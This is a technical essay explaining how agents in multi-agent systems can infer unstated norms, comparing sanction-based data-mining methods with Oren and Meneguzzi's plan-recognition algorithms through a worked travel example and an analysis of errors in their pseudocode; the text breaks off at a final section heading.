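# Inferring norms by recognizing plans

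## Norms, plans and the observer's problem

Norm identification is the task of working out which rules already hold in a society, as a newcomer must when nobody states them. These societies are mostly multi-agent systems, in which computer programs or robots with their own goals share an environment. Agents can often join and leave at any time, and one that does not know the local rules will break some of them without meaning to. One way to learn the rules is to watch the other agents, infer each one's goal, list the ways it could have reached that goal, and look for the ways that no agent takes. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) turns this idea into an algorithm, first presented at a workshop in 2013.

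A norm here means a rule in force in a society that agents are able to break. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is a norm, but a river without a bridge is not, even though it also limits where people drive. An obligation is a norm that something must occur in a given context, and a prohibition is a norm that something must not. Oren and Meneguzzi give the example of a ban on passing through London while travelling. The context is the task of travelling from one place to another, and the forbidden condition is being in London. An agent that goes from Aberdeen to Paris via London violates the norm, but an agent that is in London for some reason other than a journey does not.

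Telling newcomers the norms would be simpler than having them infer them, and may be easy where the norms are written down, but Oren and Meneguzzi list several possible obstacles: too little bandwidth to transmit all the norms, no shared vocabulary for stating them, or norms that everyone follows but nobody has made explicit. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), add that an informant may be malicious and that the norms may change. A designer who tries to load all the norms into an agent beforehand faces similar problems. In *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (2026), a review of 35 studies, Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues point out that norms can emerge from repeated interaction, differ between cultures and situations, and drift over time.

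Norm identification is easy to confuse with norm design, which researchers usually call norm synthesis. A designer looks for rules that would make a society run well, and several different sets of rules might do that equally well. IRON, a norm synthesis system that Alcaraz and colleagues describe, creates norms while the society is running and tries to prevent conflicts without regulating more than coordination requires. In norm identification, by contrast, the society either has the norm or does not, and the newcomer can be wrong about it.

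The newcomer can experiment, ask or watch. Experimenting means breaking norms to find them, and asking requires a common language and an honest informant. Watching is safer, but its evidence is more ambiguous. The clearest evidence is a sanctioning signal, a reaction that the watcher can recognize as punishment. Cranefield and colleagues give two everyday examples. Someone who sees one person shouting angrily at another understands that the first is displeased, even without hearing the words, and someone who sees a police officer writing an infringement notice knows that the officer has detected some violation. Earlier methods, from 2009 onward, mined the events that came before such signals. These methods find few signals in a society where almost everyone complies, because there is almost nothing to punish. Oren and Meneguzzi proposed plan recognition to address this problem.

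### Plans and plan libraries

In automated planning, a state is a set of facts about the world, and an action is a step from one state to another. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before an agent can perform it, and effects, the facts that it adds or removes. For instance, an agent must be at X to go from X to Y, and afterwards it is at Y and no longer at X. A goal is a condition on the final state. Freedman and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* (2019), define a plan as a sequence of actions in which each action is possible in the state that the earlier ones produce, and the final state meets the goal conditions.

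A plan library is a store of plans worked out in advance, or a set of rules for assembling them. Agents use libraries because planning from scratch is slow. An observer can use the same library to interpret what it sees if it knows what the library contains, and Oren and Meneguzzi assume that it does. They assume that all agents share one unchanging library and a sense of which options are naturally good or bad, because both reflect the physical layout of the environment. On a road network, everybody may know the routes between towns and which road is full of potholes, but a newcomer may not know that the police on one stretch enforce the speed limit strictly. The assumption matters because drivers who avoid the potholed road give no evidence of a norm against using it, and only an observer who knows about the potholes can tell.

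Oren and Meneguzzi organize the library as a hierarchical task network, a structure that breaks large tasks into smaller ones. A primitive task is an action that an agent can carry out directly, while a compound task must be broken down using a method. Each method specifies the task, the conditions under which the method applies, the subtasks, and any constraints on their order. Travelling from one city to another is a compound task, with one method for flying and another for taking the train. The flying method has three subtasks: buy a ticket, go to the airport and fly. The first and last could be primitive. Going to the airport is compound, since an agent might do it by bicycle, by car or by public transport. The library therefore yields three complete plans for flying without storing any of them whole.

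The same structure can be drawn as a tree with two kinds of branching. At a task the agent picks one of several methods, and at a method it must carry out every subtask. A plan consists of the tips that remain after all the choices, in an order that the constraints permit. The definitions have hardly changed since. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a kitchen instead of an airport, where making soup breaks down into picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking.

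### Recognizing a plan as parsing

Plan recognition runs this process backwards. The observer has some or all of an agent's actions and wants the plan, and with it the goal, that produced them. Linguists know a similar problem. A grammar generates sentences by replacing abstract symbols, such as "noun phrase", with more concrete ones until only words remain, and a parser takes a finished sentence and recovers the replacements. Oren and Meneguzzi show the correspondence with a grammar of five rules, in which T stands for a task, a for an action, and the arrow for "may be replaced by":

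- T₁ → T₂ T₃
- T₁ → T₂ T₄
- T₂ → a₁ a₂
- T₃ → a₃
- T₄ → a₄ a₅

Starting from T₁, these rules can produce exactly two strings of actions, a₁a₂a₃ and a₁a₂a₄a₅. Suppose an observer sees an agent perform a₁, a₂ and a₃. The first two actions match the right-hand side of the third rule, so they amount to T₂. The action a₃ amounts to T₃ by the fourth rule. T₂ followed by T₃ matches the first rule, so the observer infers T₁. It now knows the agent's overall task and how the agent chose to carry it out. If it had seen only a₁ and a₂, it could have inferred that T₁ was under way and T₂ was complete, but both strings would still have been possible.

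The grammar becomes a task network if each rule is read as a method, with the symbol on the left as the task and the symbols on the right as its subtasks in order. *On Natural Language Processing and Plan Recognition* (Geib and Steedman, 2007) had described the reverse translation, from task network to grammar. In its example, a method for acquiring shoes becomes a rule that replaces "acquire shoes" with "go to the store, choose shoes, buy shoes".

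The match between grammars and plans is imperfect. A grammar rule fixes the order of its parts, but a method may leave the order open, so a plain grammar needs a separate rule for each permissible order. Three subtasks that can come in any order need six rules. Geib and Steedman also argue that some ordinary plans have a structure that context-free grammars, the simple kind used above, do not capture. For example, a bank robber opens a bag, puts on the mask inside it, picks up the gun inside it, and enters the bank. Opening the bag makes it possible to put on the mask and pick up the gun, the robber must still have both on entering the bank, and these dependencies cross. This probably matters little for norm identification, because a finite library contains finitely many action sequences, and some context-free grammar can generate any given finite set, if only by listing its members.

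Missing actions are a more serious difficulty. Pynadath and Wellman, in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (2000), note that a typical parser expects the complete string, but most questions about an agent's plan come up before the agent has finished. An observer may also miss something in the middle, and Freedman and Zilberstein mention an observer that "blinks". Ramírez and Geffner (2016), in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, therefore treat recognition with this kind of grammar as parsing with missing tokens. Zhang and colleagues likewise require only that the observed actions occur in the plan in the right order, possibly with unobserved ones in between. The drawback of looser matching is that more plans fit the same observations.

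Oren and Meneguzzi chose a parser because it is simple, and they say that other recognizers could replace it. Their approach does need keyhole recognition, in which the observed agent either does not know that anyone is watching or does not care. Kautz credits the term to Cohen, Perrault and Allen, who in 1981 contrasted it with intended recognition, where the agent deliberately makes its intentions clear. The thesis *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) adds a hostile case, obstructed recognition, in which the agent knows about the observer and tries to mislead it. Most recognition methods assume the keyhole case, according to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017). The assumption is especially important for inferring norms because being watched can change whether agents comply, as when people slow down for a speed camera. If agents complied only in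 front of the observer, it could badly overestimate how far they follow the norm at other times.

### The plans that nobody uses

An agent with a goal can usually choose among several plans. If it decides to comply with the norms, it discards the plans that would violate them and picks from the rest. An observer who knows the plan library can notice that the discarded plans are missing. A run is the observed sequence of actions or states of one agent pursuing one goal. The observer recognizes the plan behind each run, then looks up the alternative plans, which start in the same state and reach the same goal. A state that occurs in the alternatives but never in the observed plans may be prohibited. A state that every agent passes through may be obligatory if some alternatives would have avoided it. If all the alternatives pass through it as well, the agents had no choice, so the observer can't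 infer a norm from their behavior.

This method works even if the observer never sees a violation or a punishment. Agents leave countless actions undone, nearly all of them irrelevant to their goals, so an observer that treated every absent action as forbidden would conclude that almost everything is forbidden. The library makes the problem feasible by letting the observer consider only actions that would have served the agent's goal, which leaves a short list of omissions to explain. A norm is still only one possible explanation. Alcaraz and colleagues judge that behavior alone cannot settle which prohibitions hold when nobody enforces them, since rare actions need not be forbidden. They grant that an observer can infer more from a missing action with a plan-based model than with simple frequency counts, but the observer then needs a model of the task and must assume that agents plan rationally.

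A small example makes it possible to compare the methods on the same data. Travelers go from A to D. There are three routes, through B, through C and through E, all equally long and equally pleasant. In the terms used above, the library holds one compound task with three methods, and each method consists of two moves. A norm that the observer does not know forbids visiting C on the way from A to D. The observer knows the routes, and it knows that every traveler starts at A and wants to reach D. It sees ten runs:

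| Route | Runs |
|---|---|
| A, B, D | 5 |
| A, E, D | 4 |
| A, C, D | 1 |

Recognizing the plans is trivial here, because a traveler's first move reveals the route. Interpreting the counts is harder. If there were no norm and each traveler chose a route at random, each route would get a little over three runs on average, and C would get one or none about 10 percent of the time. But the observer had no reason to single out C in advance, and the chance that at least one of the three routes gets so few runs is about 31 percent. The ten runs are a hint, but far from proof, that something keeps travelers away from C. The single visit to C adds to the uncertainty, because that traveler may have been breaking a norm or simply taking one of three permitted routes.

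A punishment would help the observer. In one version of the example, another agent rebukes the traveler at C, and the observer sees the rebuke. In the other, the visit is an unsanctioned violation, meaning that the observer sees the breach but no sanctioning signal follows. Cranefield and colleagues assign separate probabilities to two possible reasons for this. The agents who might have punished the traveler may not have noticed the violation, or they may have noticed and let it pass. The observer can't tell these two cases apart, or distinguish either from a visit to C in a society that has no norm about C.

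An unseen violation is one the observer misses because of a gap in its observations. Suppose that during the tenth run it sees the traveler only at A and later at D, which fits all three routes. A careful observer would leave the middle of that run blank and have nine usable runs, none of them through C. A careless one might fill the gap with the most popular route and count a sixth run through B, which turns a violation into evidence of compliance. An unseen violation can therefore make a norm that people sometimes break look as if they never break it, whereas an unsanctioned violation makes a real norm look weaker than it is.

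The early methods deal mainly with the unsanctioned kind. Cranefield and colleagues allow an observed path to be part of a longer journey, so a traveler may break a norm before or after the observed part. But they assume that the observed part has no missing stops. Oren and Meneguzzi leave partly visible runs to future work.

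## 2009 to 2013: mining the events that precede sanctions

An observer who sees a rebuke can infer that somebody has probably broken a norm, but not which norm. To find out, the observer can look at what rebuked agents did just before several rebukes and check what those cases have in common. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*. They borrowed the search from association rule mining, a data mining method for finding things that tend to occur together in large records. The stock example is a shop that discovers that many customers who buy diapers also buy beer. Here the observer looks for actions that tend to occur with a sanction. The group later added a separate algorithm for obligations, and in 2013 published a revised version of the one for prohibitions as *Identifying prohibition norms in agent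 societies*.

### Prohibitions: what happened before the rebuke

The setting is a park where agents walk, eat and sometimes drop litter. The observer records every action it can see, with the time and the agent who did it. It already knows that some events, such as yelling or head-shaking, are signs of disapproval. When agent B yells at agent A, the observer extracts A's last few actions from its record. These form an episode, such as "eat, litter, move", followed by the sanction.

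The observer then calculates the share of its episodes in which each event occurs. Any event with a large enough share becomes a candidate norm, meaning a possible reason for the sanctions. The observer builds all ordered pairs of these events, including each event paired with itself, and keeps the pairs that are frequent enough. It then does the same with longer sequences, up to the length of an episode. Repeats matter because a society might tolerate one dropped wrapper but punish two. WINEPI, the existing algorithm that the group adapted, distinguished "eat, litter" from "litter, eat" but did not consider "litter, litter", so the group added repeated events.

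Four settings control the search:

| Setting | What it determines | Value in the littering simulation |
|---|---|---|
| History length | How far back the record goes | 20 time steps |
| Window size | How many events before a sanction go into an episode | 3 |
| Identification threshold | The share of episodes in which a candidate must occur | 25, 50 or 100 percent |
| Inference frequency | How often the observer repeats the search | Every 5 time steps |

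*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* works through ten episodes of three events each. To pass, an event or sequence must occur in at least 50 percent of the episodes. Eating and littering occur in all ten and pass, but moving occurs in only four. Of the four possible pairs of eating and littering, eating directly followed by littering occurs in ten episodes, littering followed by eating in five, eating twice in a row in one, and littering twice in a row in none. The two triples that remain to be checked occur in only three and two episodes. The observer ends up with four candidates: eating, littering, eating and then littering, and littering and then eating.

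The 2010 version adds a step before the counting, since some events precede sanctions only because they happen all the time, as walking does in a park. The observer calculates each event's share of all the events in its record, whether or not a sanction followed, and deletes from the episodes every event whose share reaches a pruning threshold. If moving makes up 75 percent of all events, a pruning threshold of 50 percent removes it. The 2013 version has no such step, and moving drops out of the ten episodes only because it does not reach the identification threshold.

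Pruning is a crude filter because it removes events that are frequent overall. In a very dirty park, it would delete littering, the one event the observer is looking for. To tell eating from littering, the observer would need to know how often each goes unpunished, which neither version of the algorithm calculates.

The littering simulation had 100 agents: 50 who never littered, 46 who did, and four who did not litter and sometimes punished those who did. One agent found seven candidate norms with the threshold at 25 percent, five at 50 percent, and three at 100 percent: eating, littering, and eating followed by littering. Raising the threshold can't narrow the list further because every punished litterer in that agent's episodes had also eaten.

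The observer asks a nearby agent about its candidates one at a time, to check whether each is a norm. The whole society had identified the norm by iteration 91 of the simulation when agents could ask only punishers, and by iteration 7 when they could ask anyone who already knew the norm. The group has the observer shorten the list by mining before it asks because a full list of a society's norms may be long and mostly irrelevant, and because a newcomer with a short list of suspects is harder to mislead. They admit that the agent it asks can still lie, and suggest that the observer could instead drop some litter itself and see what happens.

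### Obligations: what failed to happen

When someone is sanctioned for violating an obligation, the cause is something they didn't do, so it doesn't appear in the record. For example, a waiter yells at a restaurant customer who orders, eats, pays and leaves without tipping. The customer also didn't do countless other things, so the record doesn't show which omission caused the yelling. The group's solution was to compare punished customers with unpunished ones.

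The observer first separates episodes with a sanction from episodes without one. It looks for frequent sequences in the punished episodes, as before, and finds, for instance, that "pay, depart" occurs in every one. It then picks out the unpunished episodes in which the customer also paid and later departed, whatever happened in between, and looks for longer sequences that these episodes share. If "pay, tip, depart" occurs in all of them, the punished customers left out the tip, and an obligation to tip after paying becomes a candidate norm. The group's example has ten episodes, six of them unpunished. Only two of the six contain both paying and departing, and both of those include a tip.

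This procedure needs two thresholds, one for punished episodes and one for unpunished episodes. Their values greatly affect how many candidates are left to ask about. In the restaurant simulation, an agent generated nine candidates with both thresholds at 100 percent and 57 with both at 50 percent.

The simulated restaurant had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not, and four waiters who punished some of the non-tippers. The clearest result came from varying the window size, the number of events the observer looked at before each sanction, with 20 rounds of inference per setting. With a window of one event, tipping was the sole candidate norm in 5 percent of the rounds and one of several in 65 percent, and the observer missed it in the other 30 percent. Tipping was the sole candidate in 55 percent of the rounds with a window of three events and in 85 percent with five. A window of ten did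 no better than five, because a customer does at most five different things before a sanction: arrive, order, eat, pay and depart. The best window therefore depends on the length of the relevant activity, which a newcomer might not know. The samples are also small, with 5 percent representing a single round.

### The ten runs, punished and unpunished

In one version of the travel example, another agent rebukes the one traveler out of ten who goes through C. The observer then has one episode, "A, C", because those are the only stops before the rebuke. With only one episode, everything in it has a frequency of 100 percent, so the identification threshold has no effect. The candidate norms are bans on being at A, on being at C, and on going from A to C.

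The pruning rule can help here only with the right threshold. The record contains 31 events, made up of three stops in each of ten runs and one rebuke. A accounts for ten of them, or 32 percent, and C for one, or 3 percent. A threshold of 50 percent keeps A as a candidate, even though every traveler starts there, because a place that each traveler visits once can't make up more than a third of the record. With a threshold of 30 percent, the observer deletes A, and a ban on C is the only candidate left. This is close to the true norm, which forbids visiting C on the way from A to D. The observer can't learn that condition, because D comes after the rebuke and the method doesn't account for where a traveler is heading.

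The obligation algorithm gives a worse result on the same data. The punished traveler and the nine unpunished ones were all at A, and five of the unpunished travelers (56 percent) went on to B. With a threshold of 50 percent for unpunished episodes, an obligation to go from A to B becomes a candidate norm, although B is only the most popular of the permitted routes. An observer who knew that B and E were two ways of doing the same thing would be unlikely to make this mistake. The false obligation disappears at a threshold of 80 percent, which the group used in one of its restaurant experiments.

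Now suppose that nobody rebukes the traveler at C. Without a sanction there is no episode, so neither algorithm has anything to count. The observer has recorded that nine out of ten travelers avoided C, but the method does not use this, and adding more runs without a sanction would not help.

### What the method needs

The observer only needs names for events and a way to recognize sanctions. It doesn't need a plan library, knowledge of the agents' goals, or a theory of how they choose. Relying on sanctions can be an advantage. In the littering simulation, nearly half of the agents litter, so an observer who looked only for things that agents avoid would have little reason to suspect a norm, but the four agents who punish littering reveal it.

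But the method relies on strong assumptions about sanctions. The observer must be able to recognize a reaction as a punishment. The group calls this a difficult problem and assumes that another part of the agent has solved it. The sanction must be visible, so a silent loss of reputation does not count. It must also come soon after the offense. If a speeding ticket arrives two days later, the speeding is no longer in the window and may no longer be in the record. There must be enough sanctions to make the frequencies meaningful, and they must be for real offenses. Savarimuthu and colleagues concede that they did not test what happens when a rogue agent punishes others at random, though they expect that asking other agents would expose it.

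The method recognizes an offense only by the sanction that follows it, so it records an unsanctioned violation as a regular event. If the norm is a prohibition, the violation increases the forbidden action's share of the whole record and brings that action closer to the pruning threshold. The effect on an obligation is more direct, because the observer uses the unpunished customers as its model of good conduct. For example, if we add an unpunished customer who didn't tip to the two who paid, tipped and left, tipping occurs in two out of three unpunished episodes, or 67 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent, the observer no longer finds the norm. At that threshold, it can find the norm only if no more than one in five unpunished customers fails to tip.

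The observer also forgets norms when sanctions stop. In one run of the restaurant simulation, the waiters punished nobody between iterations 300 and 600. Agents rechecked the norm every 50 iterations. They began to drop it around iteration 400, and all had dropped it by iteration 500, even though half of the agents in the restaurant were customers who tip. After the punishments resumed, all of the agents had found the norm again by iteration 850.

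Whether this is an error depends on what a norm is. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* distinguishes norms from conventions, such as driving on the left in ancient Rome, by the fact that violations of norms are sanctioned. On this view, a tipping rule that no waiter enforces is no longer a norm, and the agents were right to drop it. But the paper also acknowledges that sanctions may be absent because everybody has accepted the norm and follows it. An agent that deletes the norm in that case may be punished for breaking it, and has to learn it again.

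Alrawagfeh (2015), in *Using Event Calculus for Normative Reasoning of BDI agents*, makes this objection with the example of red lights. An agent who has not seen anyone run a red light for a while would conclude that running them is now allowed. The better a society obeys its norms, the sooner this happens. Alrawagfeh also points out that a newcomer who relies on sanctions to learn norms must either act at once and risk punishment or waste time waiting for others to be punished.

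Alrawagfeh's remedy is to learn permissions as well. The observer treats conduct as permitted once it has seen enough of it go unpunished, and as unknown until then. It drops a prohibition only when it has positive evidence that the conduct is now permitted. This handles the red lights well, because drivers who stop at them provide no evidence that running them is allowed. It also treats the travelers' unpunished journeys through B and E as evidence that both routes are permitted. But it does not solve the problem of the unsanctioned violation, and may make it worse, because the unpunished visit to C now counts as evidence that visiting C is permitted.

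The field of norm mining no longer depends on sanctions. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis that reviews about 15 years of this work, describes several methods that don't need them. Mahmoud and colleagues count how often agents behave in a certain way and treat frequent behavior as a potential norm, even if no one enforces it. Others extract norms from text, including contracts, laws and software bug reports. The thesis also introduces ARIA, an algorithm that learns from records of when an agent did or did not take some action. ARIA doesn't need sanctions either, but it infers the exceptions to a norm, and the designer has to find the norm itself by other means.

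Alcaraz also lists the prohibition algorithm of Savarimuthu and colleagues among the methods that work without enforcement. This seems inconsistent with the algorithm, which has nothing to search until a sanction occurs. Without sanctions, frequency counts alone can't show whether agents avoid an action or have no use for it. Plan recognition is meant to distinguish these two cases, and Lazzarin's *Norm Recognition in Multi-agents Systems* (2013) is among the works that tested it comparatively.

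## 2013: comparing the plan taken with the plans avoided

An observer who relies on data mining can't learn norms until someone is punished. Oren and Meneguzzi instead started with a society where everyone complies. They give pseudocode for three algorithms that compare the plans agents use with the plans they avoid. Algorithm 1 assumes that agents never break a norm. Algorithm 2 drops that assumption and counts evidence for and against each possible norm, and Algorithm 3 updates those counts after each run.

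### How to write down a norm

A norm has the form X_y z. The modality X is either O, for an obligation, or F, for a prohibition. The context y is a task, and the condition z is a task or state that must occur, or must not occur, while an agent carries out y. The norm in the travel example is F_travel(A,D) at(C), which means that an agent travelling from A to D must not be at C. If F were replaced with O, the agent would have to pass through C.

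The context can be a small part of a larger plan. Suppose a traveler drives to the airport and flies to Paris. Oren and Meneguzzi count every descendant of a task as one of its subtasks, so driving occurs in the context of both going to the airport and the whole journey. The observer can therefore consider a ban on cycling to the airport without assuming that the society forbids cycling in general. Someone else cycling to the shops is not evidence for or against the airport ban, because the context is different.

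This notation is simpler than most. Researchers usually state a norm's condition as a logical formula, which can cover many states at once, but Oren and Meneguzzi allow only a task or a fully specified state. This restriction doesn't matter in the travel example, because only the traveler's location changes. If the states also included the weather, being at C in the rain and at C in the sun would be different states, and the observer would need to learn about each separately. Oren and Meneguzzi argue that the notation can still express every norm their algorithm could detect, because the plan library determines which states an agent can pass through.

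The algorithm also doesn't generalize from one journey to another. The ban on passing through London applies to travel between any two places, and the notation can express this with variables. But an observer who sees travelers avoid C on the way from A to D learns the rule only for trips from A to D, and would have to learn it again for trips from A to anywhere else.

### Algorithm 1: anything done is permitted

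The observer starts with a set of runs. They can come from one agent over a long period, from many agents, or from a mixture, and the algorithm does not record which agent produced which run. The observer keeps three lists. The first contains the possible obligations, and at the start it holds every obligation that the notation can express. The second contains the possible prohibitions and the third contains whatever is certainly not prohibited, and both start out empty. The observer then does the following for each run:

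1. It recognizes the plan, including all of the tasks and subtasks.
2. It records everything the agent did as not prohibited in that context. This follows from the assumption that agents never break norms.
3. It deletes from the possible obligations in that context everything the agent did not do.
4. It generates all the other plans that start in the same state and reach the same goal.
5. It adds to the possible prohibitions whatever those plans contain and the agent avoided, and then removes anything that is on the list of things not prohibited.

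In the travel example, suppose the observer sees a run through B, then one through E, and then one through C. The table shows the three lists after each run, for places only. A is missing because a state counts only if the agent enters it during the task, and the traveler starts there.

| Latest run | Not prohibited | Possibly prohibited | Possibly obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | B, D | C, E | B, D |
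| Through E | B, D, E | C | D |
| Through C | B, C, D, E | None | D |

After the first run, the observer suspects that C and E are prohibited, because each lies on a route that the traveler could have taken and did not. The second run rules out a prohibition on E and shows that nobody has to visit B. The observer is left with the correct prohibition, the one on C, after only two runs and without having seen a violation or a punishment. The third run visits C, and the observer drops that prohibition permanently, because the algorithm never takes anything off its list of things that are not prohibited. After all ten runs, the observer has no prohibitions left, whatever order the runs come in.

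Reaching the right answer after two runs is weak evidence that the algorithm can detect a norm, because two travelers who take different routes always leave the third as a suspect, whether or not there is a norm. Without a norm, if travelers chose among the three routes at random, the chance that at least one route was still unused would be 78 percent after three runs, 8 percent after nine and about 0.1 percent after twenty. An observer using Algorithm 1 needs enough runs to make coincidence unlikely, but the algorithm doesn't indicate how many are enough, and it lists a place unvisited in three runs the same way as one unvisited in three hundred.

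The observer also needs many runs to identify obligations. After one run, everything the traveler did looks obligatory, and the observer can rule out an obligation only when a later traveler does something else. Oren and Meneguzzi saw many false obligations when they gave an earlier version of the algorithm only a few runs on a simulated road network. The observer deletes nothing from its list of possible obligations for a context it has never seen. If nobody has traveled from A to another town G, the list still contains an obligation to pass through every place on the map on the way to G. A newcomer should therefore ignore the list for any task it has not watched someone perform.

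The worked example in the paper differs from the pseudocode in how possible obligations are removed. An observer sees a single run of five primitive tasks and recognizes a plan for a larger task, t₁. The possible obligations in the context of t₁ include t₂, t₃ and t₄. Oren and Meneguzzi then consider an alternative plan, which adds t₉ and t₁₀ to the possible prohibitions. They say it also removes some of the possible obligations, apparently including t₃, which the agent could have skipped under the alternative. In Algorithm 1, however, alternative plans affect only the prohibitions, and an obligation is removed only when the agent in another run fails to meet it.

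The pseudocode seems better than the rule in the worked example. That rule discards steps that the agent could have skipped, although performing them is weak evidence of an obligation, and keeps steps that every plan includes, which are no evidence at all. In the travel example, it would delete the obligation to visit B after one run through B. This is the correct result there, but the rule would do the same if the society did oblige travelers to visit B.

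### Algorithms 2 and 3: keeping count

Oren and Meneguzzi describe Algorithm 1 as, in a sense, the dual of the methods that rely on sanctions. It fails if anyone breaks the norms, whereas those methods need violations to work. An observer's mistake can do as much damage as a real violation. Lazzarin, whose thesis Oren supervised, points out that if the observer misses part of a journey and wrongly guesses that the traveler took a forbidden road, the algorithm permanently rules out a ban on that road.

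Algorithm 2 keeps two counters for every possible norm, one for evidence in its favor and one for evidence against it. Algorithm 3 updates them after each run. Everything the agent did counts in favor of an obligation to do it and against a prohibition on doing it. Everything in an alternative plan that the agent avoided counts in favor of a prohibition on doing it.

Once it has processed all the runs, the observer divides the evidence for each norm by the evidence against it and keeps the norm if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which is separate for obligations and prohibitions. If there is no evidence against a norm, the observer can't calculate a ratio, so it keeps a prohibition automatically but keeps an obligation only if there is some evidence for it. Finally, if the same step is both obligatory and prohibited in the same context, the observer deletes both norms.

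Oren and Meneguzzi don't recommend values for the thresholds. Cranefield and colleagues used 0.5 when they later tested the algorithm, so this example uses 0.5 for both. In the ten runs, nine travelers avoided C and one visited it, which gives the prohibition on C a ratio of 9 to 1. That is far above the threshold, so a single visit no longer rules out the prohibition. The algorithm ignores sanctions, so it also makes no difference whether anyone rebuked that traveler.

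The ratio is 5 to 5, or 1, for B and 6 to 4, or 1.5, for E. Both are above 0.5, so the observer provisionally treats B and E as prohibited too. Whether its final answer is right depends on the check for contradictions, which can remove B and E only if they also appear as obligations.

### An error in the pseudocode

The check removes B and E, but in the printed version it also removes C. Algorithm 3 has a counter for evidence against each obligation, but no line of the pseudocode increases it, so it stays at zero and the observer keeps an obligation to do anything that any agent has done. One traveler visited C, so visiting C becomes an obligation. The observer also has a prohibition for C, so it deletes both. After the ten runs, only an obligation to reach D remains.

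The same thing happens to every prohibition that someone breaks. The violation creates an obligation to do the forbidden thing, with no evidence against it, and the obligation and the prohibition cancel out. A prohibition survives only if the observer never sees anyone break it, and Algorithm 1 could already handle that case. As printed, the extension does not do what Oren and Meneguzzi designed it to do.

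This is probably a missing line rather than a flaw in the idea. The paper describes the second counter as a record of how often an obligation appears not to be valid, so it was evidently meant to increase. The obvious place for the missing line is next to the one that counts evidence for a prohibition. If an alternative plan contains a step that the agent skipped, that should count as evidence for a prohibition on the step and against an obligation to perform it. This would mirror how the algorithm treats steps that the agent did perform. The correction is not in the paper but is inferred from the counter's stated purpose.

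The pseudocode also has a smaller misprint. When an agent avoids a state, the code reads the counter for the right prohibition but writes the increased value to a different one. Followed literally, the pseudocode would leave the evidence for a ban on C at zero. The ratio of 9 to 1 is based on the observer updating the counter it has just read.

With both corrections, the ten runs give these results:

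| Place | Visited | Avoided | Ratio for a prohibition | Ratio for an obligation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| C | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.11 | Prohibited |
| E | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.67 | Neither |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 | No evidence against | Obligatory |

B and E pass both tests, so the check for contradictions deletes them. C passes only the prohibition test and D only the obligation test. The observer correctly concludes that C is prohibited, but wrongly concludes that reaching D is obligatory.

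The algorithm treats moves between places the same way. The moves from A to C and from C to D have the same counts as C itself, so the algorithm also outputs a prohibition on each of them. The observer therefore lists three norms where the society has one. This is harmless here because a traveler who obeys any of the three also obeys the other two.

### How much the thresholds matter

The result for E was correct by a margin of one traveler. With both thresholds at 0.5, the observer considers a place on one of the three routes prohibited if no more than a third of the travelers visit it, and obligatory if at least two thirds do. Between those limits the two norms cancel out. E falls between them because four of the ten travelers went there. If one of those four had gone through B instead, E would have had only three visits, and the observer would have considered it prohibited.

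The result is worse if the society has no norm. Suppose nine travelers split evenly among the three routes. Six travelers avoid each place and three visit it, so the prohibition ratio is 2. The ratio for an obligation is exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, so nothing cancels the prohibitions. The observer concludes that B, C and E are forbidden and that no permitted route leads from A to D.

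A higher threshold for prohibitions would help. With a threshold of 3, the observer would keep the prohibition on C, which has a ratio of 9, and drop the ones on B and E without needing the check for contradictions. But the right threshold depends on the number of routes. With three equally popular routes, travelers avoid each one twice for every time they use it. With ten, they avoid each one nine times, so C's ratio of 9 would be normal even without a prohibition. A single threshold for the whole society therefore can't suit tasks with different numbers of plans. Bayesian methods reduce this problem by comparing how probable each run would be with and without a given norm.

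The ratio also depends on how the library divides up the plans. Algorithm 3 adds one for each alternative plan that contains the avoided place, rather than one for each run. If there were two roads from C to D, the library would have two plans through C, and every traveler who went through B or E would add two to the evidence for a ban on C. The ratio would rise from 9 to 18 although the travelers' behavior had not changed. A busy crossroads could therefore look forbidden simply because many plans include it.

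Oren and Meneguzzi say that an additive rule would work as well as a ratio. For example, an observer could subtract the number of visits to a place from the number of times travelers avoided it. This gives 8 for C, 2 for E and 0 for B. But the difference grows with the amount of data. After 100 runs in the same proportions, E would have a difference of 20, more than twice C's current 8, so the observer would need to keep raising the threshold.

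Algorithm 2 also brings back some of the irrelevant omissions that the plan library was supposed to exclude. Algorithm 1 treats a place as possibly prohibited only if some alternative plan passes through it. Algorithm 2 starts with a counter for every possible prohibition and keeps each prohibition that has no evidence against it, even if there is none for it. Oren and Meneguzzi mention this rule but don't defend it. If the map contained a village that was on no route from A to D, the observer would list it as prohibited on that journey. Such false prohibitions would not change what a traveler does, but they would make the list much longer. The observer could avoid them by requiring at least one piece of evidence for a prohibition, as it already does for an obligation.

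### Steps that nobody can skip

The false obligation to reach D arises because every route from A to D ends at D, so everyone who completes the journey satisfies it. The thresholds don't cause this error, and more data would not correct it. Algorithm 1 makes the same mistake. Any step common to every plan for a task produces the same result, such as going to an airport that all flights leave from.

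Oren and Meneguzzi suggest that these results may be false positives, or informal conventions that agents follow because they have no other choice or because the alternatives are less useful to them. The second interpretation is hard to accept for D, because no one can travel from A to D without arriving at D, so no one could break the norm. It makes more sense for steps that agents could skip but rarely want to, such as buying a ticket in advance when it is cheaper.

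They plan to filter out obligations where the agent had no alternative. This would be simple, since the observer has already generated the alternative plans. The filter would keep an obligation only if at least one of these plans left out the step. In the travel example, it would delete the obligation to reach D, leaving only the prohibition on C and its two moves.

They also say that the number of possible obligations will increase as the observer processes more runs. This can't be true of Algorithm 1, which starts with all possible obligations and only deletes them. It does fit the printed version of Algorithm 3, in which every new step an agent takes creates an obligation and nothing counts against it. With the missing line restored, more runs would add some obligations and eliminate others.

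### Places that other prohibitions cut off

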